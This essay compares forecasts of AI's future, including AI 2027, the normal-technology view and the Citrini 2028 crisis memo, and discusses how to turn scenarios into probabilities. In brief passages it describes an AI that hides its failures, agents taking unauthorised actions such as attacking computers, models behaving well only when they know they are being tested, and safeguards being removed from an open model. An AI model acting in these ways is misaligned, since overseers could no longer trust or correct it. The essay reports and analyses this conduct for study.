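Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but he says this will "merely buy us time". He expects new firms to help older ones adopt it, or to drive them out of business. This argument is more convincing for a software company, which a start-up can undercut within months, than for a hospital or a court. But in the example above, the extra time would let most workers avoid losing their jobs.

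### The visions side by side

The table lists the answers to the five questions under each vision. "Amodei, hopeful" refers to *Machines of Loving Grace*, and "Amodei, worried" refers to his 2026 essays.

| Vision | Capability growth | Diffusion | Reliability | Gains | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, hopeful | Very fast | Fast, though experiments, laws and habits slow it | Good, by assumption | Widespread if people work hard at it | Democracies cooperate and keep the lead |
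| Amodei, worried | Very fast, and accelerating | Fast in most places | Uncertain, but careful developers can improve it | Very unequal without taxes and income support | Too slow at present, but able to act |
| Barnett and colleagues | Enough for every job eventually | Nearly complete in the long run | No answer | Enormous, with no answer about who owns them | Able to delay automation but not prevent it |
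| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual, because AI needs real-world experience | Decades | Imperfect, so people need other controls too | Dependent on policy | Able to adapt as the technology spreads |
| *AI 2027*, race | Explosive once AI automates AI research | Very fast after superintelligence | Fails, and the AI hides it | None for people in the end | Leaders ignore a warning because they fear China |
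| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Explosive after a short delay | Very fast after superintelligence | Good, after a change of method | Widespread wealth, but concentrated power | Leaders act on the warning |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual growth is enough | Wide, across the economy, government and culture | Possibly good for each agent | Increasingly beyond people's control | Less and less responsive to people |
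| Yudkowsky and Soares | Reaches superintelligence at an unknown date | Almost irrelevant | Fails with present methods | None | Must ban superintelligence worldwide |

Changing one assumption at a time shows what divides two visions. If we start with Amodei's hopeful essay but assume the AI is unreliable, the result looks much like the race ending. If we assume instead that the AI is reliable but its owners keep the gains, we get the unequal economy he warned about in 2026. Neither change alters the forecast of AI capability. The same person can hold both hope and fear, as Amodei does.

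*AI 2027* makes the same point with its two endings. The technology is the same in both until the committee decides, so a reader who finds the slowdown ending more believable must be more optimistic about the committee or safety research, not more sceptical about AI.

If we instead assume that AI spreads slowly, the result is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through trials. A misbehaving agent can do less damage if few organisations have trusted it with anything important, and legislators have years to correct their mistakes. The normal-technology view therefore rejects the assumption of fast diffusion that most hopeful and fearful visions share, rather than falling halfway between them.

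The answers also affect one another. A company that catches its payroll agent making mistakes will probably delay giving it more work, so poor reliability can slow diffusion. In the race ending, this protection fails because the AI seems trustworthy. Fast diffusion gives institutions less time to respond, but they may also see the problems sooner.

### What both sides expect before strong AGI

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they didn't find any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by the two teams, explains why.

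Their explanation depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do more cheaply and quickly. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until such systems exist. When it automates one task, people move to another, and whatever AI can't do limits the overall pace.

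A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows why this limit matters. If AI takes over a fraction a of the time that a research project needs, and does that part s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people. If it takes over half of the work, the project goes only about twice as fast. If it takes over 90%, the project goes about 9 times as fast, and if it takes over all of it, 100 times as fast. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last 10% of the work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate is consistent with both teams' views, since neither expects a dramatic acceleration while people still do an important part of the research.

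They disagree about whether those last tasks will ever disappear. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate all of AI research, after which progress will accelerate dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need a great deal of experience in the real world. If gathering that experience made up 10% of the work and couldn't be sped up, the overall speed-up could never exceed tenfold, however fast the AI became. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds better versions of itself.

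In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, so they considered the *AI 2027* scenario plausible but faster than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet all five thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

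Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that expectation may already be out of date. By September 2026, Alberto was citing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. If the solution is sound and people contributed little to it, both teams underestimated AI in at least one field. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, because a proof requires no laboratory and other mathematicians can check it.

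The two teams also agree that current AI should not run critical systems on its own. Both want developers to be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them, and both want governments to have enough expertise to notice if a company is secretly automating its research. A voter can support these policies without deciding which team is right about the 2030s.

The two views still differ about the longer term, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between them. Averaging the forecast dates doesn't produce one. If one person expects strong AGI in 2032 because AI will automate research, and another expects it in 2080 because organisations change slowly, neither has given us a reason to expect it in 2056.

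### Building a set of scenarios

Authors who write a single scenario choose assumptions they find likely or interesting. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tried to cover a wider range in *The future of AI* by using two main variables. The first is whether AI research becomes automated and leads quickly to general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower products. The second is whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among many.

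Two variables with two values each give only four combinations. In *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, CFG used additional factors to produce five scenarios, each with its own assumptions and two endings. They range from Plateau, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Between these are Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete; and Diplomacy, in which countries cooperate.

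Plateau shows how the method works. It assumes that developers run out of good training data, agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI tries one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares collapse, but cheap AI tools spread and people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival then releases a comparable model that anyone can download, somebody removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack businesses and local governments.

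The second ending is hardly a plateau, so a scenario's assumptions are a better guide than its name. The two endings also show that slower progress doesn't guarantee safety. Wide access to AI makes life better in the hopeful ending but gives criminals a powerful weapon in the grim one.

Even a careful set of scenarios leaves out most possibilities. If each of the five questions in the table had three possible answers, there would be 3^5 = 243 combinations, and ten endings could cover at most about 4% of them. Many of the others would make little sense, but some might be quite likely. CFG's two main variables also don't include reliability or the distribution of gains, so a reader has to look for them in the details of each story.

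CFG also rules out any future without major disruption, on the grounds that even today's AI can change work and culture if enough people use it. That may be right, but it is a conclusion about the world, and someone who disagrees won't find their view among the five scenarios. The scenarios are also not necessarily equally likely, and the real future may not resemble any of them.

In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but in METR's latest tests at that point, agents finished tasks that take people about a week. CFG never predicted that Plateau would happen, so this doesn't count against its method. Anyone who still thinks a plateau is likely, though, should now imagine one that begins later and at a higher level of capability.

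### Signposts before the end of 2028

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would make one scenario more likely than another. New benchmark records are poor signposts for choosing between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view, because both teams expected them. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on better measures. In the meantime, we can look for evidence on the three largest disagreements, which are about diffusion, reliability and the distribution of gains.

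We can track diffusion by watching entry-level office jobs outside the technology industry. If the number of these jobs in a large economy falls by a quarter by the end of 2028, while the firms that used to offer them produce as much as before, that would support Amodei and surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. It would also count against *AI 2027*, which said the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029. If the number barely changes even though agents do well on long and difficult tests, the normal-technology view becomes more likely. The figure of a quarter is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it now prevents anyone from moving it later. Requiring that output not fall helps exclude an ordinary recession.

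The key evidence on reliability is how often agents take serious unauthorised actions, such as attacking computers outside their task. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare successive generations of models in situations the developers didn't train for. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small, these actions should become rarer even as models become more capable. If unauthorised actions become more common despite serious efforts to prevent them, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

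A fall would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because a capable model might behave well only while it knows people are testing it. Amodei himself notes that models can behave differently in different circumstances. Evaluators should also examine records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Even then, good behaviour from the models of 2028 would not prove that a superintelligence would behave well.

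The disagreement over gains is partly about whether ordinary people will keep enough power to claim a share. Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", so he evidently thinks the public could still impose one. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this power as governments and companies stop needing them.

A government's response to the first large and lasting loss of jobs to AI would be useful evidence. If it taxes AI companies or capital gains to pay for long-term income support, people still have considerable influence. If it cuts taxes for AI companies and leaves displaced workers to manage alone, the fears of Kulveit and colleagues look more justified. One law wouldn't be conclusive, since they describe a process that could continue long after 2028. And if few people lose their jobs to AI by then,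 we will learn something about the diffusion of AI but almost nothing about who will receive the gains.

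## Turning a scenario into a probability

Readers need a rough idea of how likely a scenario is before they can use signposts to raise or lower their confidence in it. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a good scenario to practise on. The investment research firm published it in February as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have displaced large numbers of American office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

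Citrini Research calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for a fall in share prices that week. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, put the scenario's probability at 10% to 15%, according to a summary of his Odd Lots podcast interview, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

### From cheap software to unpaid mortgages

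The memo contains many invented news items and company results, but its argument comes down to seven steps:

1. By late 2025, coding agents are good enough for a competent developer to copy an ordinary business software product within weeks. Customers use this threat to bargain, and one of them gets a 30% discount.
2. Software companies lose revenue, dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI. They charge by the user, so a client that dismisses 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences.
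3. From early 2027, people's own agents compare prices and avoid card fees for them. Delivery apps and card issuers suffer, because they relied on customers who couldn't be bothered to shop around.
4. Displaced office workers spend less, and many take worse jobs, which pushes down wages there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
5. Companies that sell to consumers earn less, so they dismiss more people and buy more AI.
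6. Software companies default on loans from private investment funds. Life insurers hold many of these loans, and markets crash in November 2027.
7. Homeowners who borrowed sensibly start to miss mortgage payments. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and the government still has no comprehensive plan.

The most important part of the scenario is the loop between lost jobs and lost spending, which Citrini Research thinks has "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, companies invest less when their customers stop buying. In the memo, companies keep buying AI because it saves them money. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

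A fairly small number of layoffs does a lot of economic damage because office workers are well paid. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. It assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%.

### What Citadel Securities disputes

Two days later, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight first objects that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Survey data showed no sudden rise in the share of Americans who used AI at work every day, and job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before.

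He also thinks the price of computing would limit the loop. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, which would raise its price. Once an agent cost more than the person it would replace, employers would stop replacing people. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) returned to this point in April and argued that computing and power were likely to limit AI more than the models' ability.

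Prices since then give him some support. In a forum discussion also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a commenter quotes the memo's claim that an agent could do a $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. But by October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a *day*. Those researchers are unusually heavy users, and the price of a given ability tends to fall, so the brake may not hold for long.

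Flight's third objection comes from national accounting. Somebody has to buy whatever an economy produces, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is a good reply to the memo's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the memo, because companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres during the boom, which counts as investment. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is shrinking, so output and demand fall together.

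Finally, Flight expects democratic governments to respond with taxes and spending before things get this bad. A forum commenter agrees that the US government and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, could stop the spiral by giving people money. But even if there is a 95% chance that they get it right, the memo describes the other 5%.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Citrini Research names the borrower that defaults, the size of its loan and the newspaper that reports it. Details like these make the crisis easier to picture, but every one of them makes the memo as a whole less likely to come true. By the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

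P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

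Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and they seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how likely it was.

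The same thing can happen with the memo. "Unemployment will pass 10% by June 2028" may sound far-fetched, while "agents will replace office workers, who will stop spending, and unemployment will pass 10% by then" sounds plausible. Yet the first statement is true whenever the second is, and would also be true if a war or a banking crisis pushed unemployment past 10% by that date.

Counting cases helps people avoid rating a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of people gave a higher figure for the narrower group, but only about 25% did when asked for the number of men out of 100. A reader of the memo can imagine 100 ways the next two years might go, then estimate how many include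 unemployment above 10% and how many of those have agents as the cause.

It also helps to remove details that the argument doesn't need. In the memo, the software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. The crisis would be much the same if Zendesk repaid its loan and other companies defaulted, so a reader estimating the probability of the crisis should ignore Zendesk.

### Multiplying the steps

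With those details gone, we can reduce the memo to four claims and estimate each one on the assumption that the previous ones have come true. The probability of the whole story is then

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

The table does this for two imaginary readers, with illustrative numbers.

| Claim | Sceptical reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| A. By the end of 2027, agents can do much of the work in ordinary office jobs for less than people cost | 0.5 | 0.7 |
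| B. Employers then dismiss enough people to cut consumer spending noticeably | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C. The lost spending and bad debts then cause a financial crisis | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D. Governments then fail to keep unemployment below 10% up to June 2028 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All four | 2.4% | about 15% |

The worried reader thinks each claim is more likely than not, but she gives the whole story only about 15%, at the top of van Geelen's range. The two readers never differ by more than 0.3 on a single claim, yet her final figure is more than six times his. They disagree most about C, where her number is double his. They would therefore learn more from discussing how banks and insurers would cope with the losses than from arguing again about how clever agents will become.

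### When multiplying gives too low a number

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which combines several errors.

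One error is to split a claim into more steps without raising the probability of each. Four steps at 60% each give the whole claim a probability of 13%, while eight give it 1.7%. If each of the four steps is split into two equally likely ones, each new step should get about 77%, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. People rarely assign probabilities that high, let alone the 95% or 99% that would be right for some small steps.

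Another is to forget that later steps become likelier once earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is obviously stronger than he seemed at the start, so he deserves much better than 50% at the sixth. In the memo, suppose mass dismissals of office workers have a 20% chance and a collapse in house prices has a 10% chance. Multiplying these gives 2%. But if prices would collapse in 40% of the cases where the dismissals happen, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

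The remaining error is to ignore other routes to the same outcome. The sceptical reader's 2.4% covers only the route in the memo, but share prices could also fall by a third because agents *disappoint* and investors regret what they spent on data centres. Octagon AI, an automated site that analyses prediction markets, describes a similar forecast by the consultancy Deloitte, in which businesses cut back after investing too much in AI and unemployment rises to 6.5%.

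Flight's rebuttal has a similar weakness. He lists five things that must all happen for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand: adoption speeds up, machines replace nearly all labour, governments do nothing, investment absorbs very little of the profits, and computing grows without limit. If each independently had a 30% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.24%. But the memo's scenario doesn't require machines to replace nearly all labour. Unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel Securities published the rebuttal, so a rise to 10.2% would put about six more people in every hundred out of work.

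Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of the scenario if the list of steps is sensible and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. As a check, a reader can also estimate the probability of the outcome directly, without going through the steps.

### How often unemployment has reached 10%

The official monthly figures for American unemployment begin in 1948. Since then, the rate has been 10% or higher in three periods: from September 1982 to June 1983, in October 2009, and from April to July 2020. That makes 15 months out of about 945, or 1.6%.

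The memo's figure of 10.2% has appeared in the news before. Moeller, in *U.S. Jobless Rate Exceeds 10% While Payrolls Decline*, reported that rate for October 2009, although officials later revised it to 10.0%. The Economic Policy Institute noted in its *Fact sheet* that the rate had exceeded 10% for the first time in 26 years. Calculated Risk (2020), in *July Employment Report*, reported 10.2% again for July 2020, when the rate was already falling.

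To judge the memo, we need the chance that unemployment reaches 10% at some point in a given period, so it is better to count the three episodes than the 15 months. Three episodes in about 79 years is one every 26 years or so. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a new one in the 19 months from December 2026 to June 2028 is

1 − e^(−3 × 1.58/79) ≈ 6%.

Three episodes are very few, and the figure depends on where we start counting. Including the 1930s, when unemployment stayed high for years, would raise it.

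We might lower the probability a little because unemployment was only 4.28% in early 2026, but unemployment can rise quickly from a low level. The rate was 4.6% in June 2007, a little over two years before it reached 10%, and 3.5% in February 2020, two months before it passed 14%.

The three episodes followed high interest rates, a banking crisis and a pandemic. New technology caused none of them, so 6% is best treated as the chance of reaching 10% by some route *other* than the memo's. The sceptical reader can add it to his estimate for the memo:

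0.024 + 0.976 × 0.06 ≈ 8%.

The same calculation gives the worried reader about 20%. For the sceptic, most of the risk of very high unemployment comes from causes unrelated to agents.

### What the prediction market measures

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 29 cents, traders are treating the event as about 29% likely. Kalshi, an American exchange, opened a contract on "the Citrini scenario" three days after the memo appeared. Kalshi reported that the price soon rose from about 10% to over 30%, with more than $14 million traded. Octagon AI gave the price as 29% in June 2026. The latest price available was 31%, shown in the middle of that month on Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a page where people can buy the contract.

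That is about twice van Geelen's estimate for his own scenario. But the contract covers something different. It pays if at least three of these five things appear in official releases before July 2028:

- Unemployment exceeds 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract opened.
- Zillow's index of house prices falls more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix.
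- Workers' share of national income falls below 50% in any quarter.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

None of these conditions involves AI. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 would have met at least three of them, since shares lost more than half their value, house prices in Phoenix collapsed and consumer prices fell. A trader who expects an ordinary financial crisis can therefore buy the contract without believing anything in the memo.

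The crash in the memo might not meet the contract's condition on shares. A 38% fall from a peak of about 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 at roughly 4,960, which is more than 30% below its starting level only if the index was above about 7,086 when the contract opened. The contract would pay in the memo's scenario even if that condition fails, because unemployment passes 10%, San Francisco house prices fall 11% and workers' share of the economy drops to 46%.

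We can also compare the price with related contracts. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reports a 75% chance that unemployment passes 7% before 2030, a 60% chance that it passes 8% and a 47% chance that it passes 9%. If the pattern continues, the chance that it passes 10% is about 35%. Spreading that risk evenly over the years gives about a 22% chance that this happens before July 2028. The Citrini contract could pay without such high unemployment, but then three of the other four conditions would have to be met. A price of about 30% therefore looks rather high.

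One possible reason is that people buy the contract as insurance. Somebody whose job and savings would both suffer in a crash might pay 30 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 20% chance of paying a dollar, because the money would arrive when she needed it most. The price would then be higher than the probability traders assign to a crash.

The table compares these numbers. They answer four different questions, so there would be no point in averaging them.

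| Number | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|
| 2.4% and 15% (illustrative) | The four claims in the memo all come true by June 2028 |
| 10% to 15% (van Geelen) | "The scenario", without a list of what would count |
| About 6% (historical rate) | Unemployment reaches 10% by June 2028 for reasons like those of the past |
| 29% to 31% (Kalshi traders, June 2026) | Any three of the five conditions are met before July 2028, whatever the cause |

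### The indicators in late 2026

In the memo, the S&P 500 "flirted with 8000" in October 2026. The real index was at 7,823.60 around 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The memo's guess was good, but almost anyone optimistic about AI companies would have expected share prices to rise, so its accuracy is little evidence that a crash will follow.

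By early November, the index had slipped to 7,385, the level shown in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). It would have to fall another third to reach the memo's level. Later that month, investors were selling AI stocks. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that traders' odds of the index passing 8,000 before year-end had been 72% on 13 October.

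In the memo's crisis, the companies that supply AI keep doing well while their customers' employees lose their jobs. If AI shares fall first and office workers keep their jobs, that is a different scenario, though it is easy to mistake for the start of that crisis.

The near-zero odds of a recession in 2026 suggest that unemployment was still far below 10% in November. They are consistent with the memo, in which the recession begins in the first half of 2027. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are a better indicator to watch next. In the memo, claims reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, mostly from office workers.

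### Are such numbers reliable enough to use?

Octagon AI's own model gave the Citrini contract an 18.9% chance of paying out. The decimal place is false precision, because nobody can distinguish 18.9% from 18.8%. It is unclear whether anyone can distinguish even 19% from 5%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines three ways to justify a probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as physicists can, but there is no such theory of how AI will affect the world. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people who estimate the probability this way are mostly expressing a feeling as a number.

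Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions don't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. In 300 comparable cases, we would expect about three events if the first is right and probably none if the second is. We will never have 300 such cases for human extinction. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

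Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps doesn't avoid this criticism, because someone still has to estimate each one. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for six premises about power-seeking AI and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10%.

The criticism applies only partly to Citrini's scenario. Economists have 79 years of data on unemployment and know a fair amount about how bad loans turn into crises. But no economy has lost a large share of its office jobs to software within two years, so a reader's estimate for that step will be much less reliable than her estimates for the others.

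Defenders of such numbers have two main replies. The first, much like Roache's reply to Nordmann, is that ignoring a risk is also a judgement about it, and giving a number at least lets others see and challenge that judgement. The second, related reply comes from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He argues in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frankfurtian Probabilities* (2024) that a probability doesn't have to rest on a lot of information. We can give 50% to heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin we know is biased when we don't know which way. A few tosses would quickly change the second estimate, but until then it is the right one to bet on.

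The other reply is that a decision may not need a precise probability. The $20 million programme in the earlier example, which would prevent a tenth of a $100 billion loss, is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. The sceptical and worried readers' estimates for the memo differ sixfold, but both are far above 0.2%, so the two readers could support the same programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when the plausible range includes the probability at which the decision changes. If the programme cost $800 million, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 8%. The sceptic would reject it, the worried reader would accept it, and there would be no good way to show which was right. They would do better to look for a cheaper programme, or one that would also help in an ordinary recession.

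### Ranges, faulty models and missing futures

Reporting a range such as "2% to 15%" is more honest than reporting "7.3%" because it shows how far apart reasonable estimates are. But somebody who has to bet still needs a single number. If she finds the two readers equally convincing, she should use the average, about 9%. The range then indicates how much she should expect to change her mind as evidence comes in.

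Even a range can be too narrow if both ends come from the same faulty reasoning. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, an error they could not have found by checking their arithmetic.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) sets out how to allow for this. Let M mean that the reasoning behind an estimate is sound, and let E be the event. Then

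P(E) = P(M) × P(E given M) + P(not M) × P(E given not M).

Suppose the sceptical reader is 80% sure that his four steps describe the problem properly. If they don't, he would put the chance of such a crisis at 10%. His estimate becomes

0.8 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 3.9%,

which is more than half as high again as before. The worried reader, with the same doubts, would go from about 15% to 14%.

Correcting for a possible mistake in the analysis matters most when the estimated probability is very small. If an analyst calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the total is about one in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possible mistake. The second 1% is the weak point, because someone who doesn't know how the analysis went wrong has little basis for estimating it.

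A list of scenarios can also be incomplete, and people tend not to notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) by showing people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asking how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but they gave only 14%.

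It therefore makes sense to set aside some probability for futures that nobody has described. For example, a reader might give 45% to office employment barely changing by June 2028, 30% to a slow decline without a crisis, 10% to a collapse in AI investment and 5% to something like the memo. This leaves 10% for everything else. If she thinks unemployment would pass 10% in a fifth of those unlisted futures, they add two percentage points to her overall probability of unemployment that high.

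The right size for this reserve is partly a matter of judgement, but past surprises give some guidance. In 2018, few people would have included a pandemic in their economic scenarios for 2020, yet Covid-19 brought the highest unemployment since monthly figures began.

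## How earlier forecasts have turned out

A reader can judge how far to trust a new forecast by looking at old ones, provided that somebody wrote them down and later checked them. A common way to check a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, she scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. A colleague who said 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.0025 and the colleague still scores 0.25.

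### What one event can show

The forecaster who said 5% looks foolish when the event happens, but she may have been right. Suppose that the event really had a 5% chance. Over many events like it, her average score would be

0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475,

while her colleague's would stay at 0.25. More generally, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes. The second term is due to luck, so skill can't remove it.

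A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and luck still has a large effect over ten events. About 7% of the time, someone who is perfectly calibrated at 90% will get seven or fewer out of ten right.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a near-perfect Brier score by forecasting that the sun will rise, so scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions.

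### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average rating of "good" or better, which he counted as accurate. The judges gave the highest ratings to the forecasts of business computers and satellite television, and the lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

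Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they presumably put the first hundred higher than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance, their average Brier score was

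0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Muehlhauser thinks the book's forecasts were hugely overconfident, but he lists some reasons for caution. Many of the forecasts were vague, and the book denied that it was trying to predict anything in particular. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell how hard the questions were.

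Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, a much higher share than for the list as a whole. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that somebody who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in transport, medicines, materials and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI, but "pervasive business use of computers" required much less capable machines than doing every job would. Kay also notes that automated department stores were feasible by 1998 but people didn't want them.

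### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to one date, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

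Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. People such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

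Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Of the people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. The first group may know more, but people who think human-level AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it.

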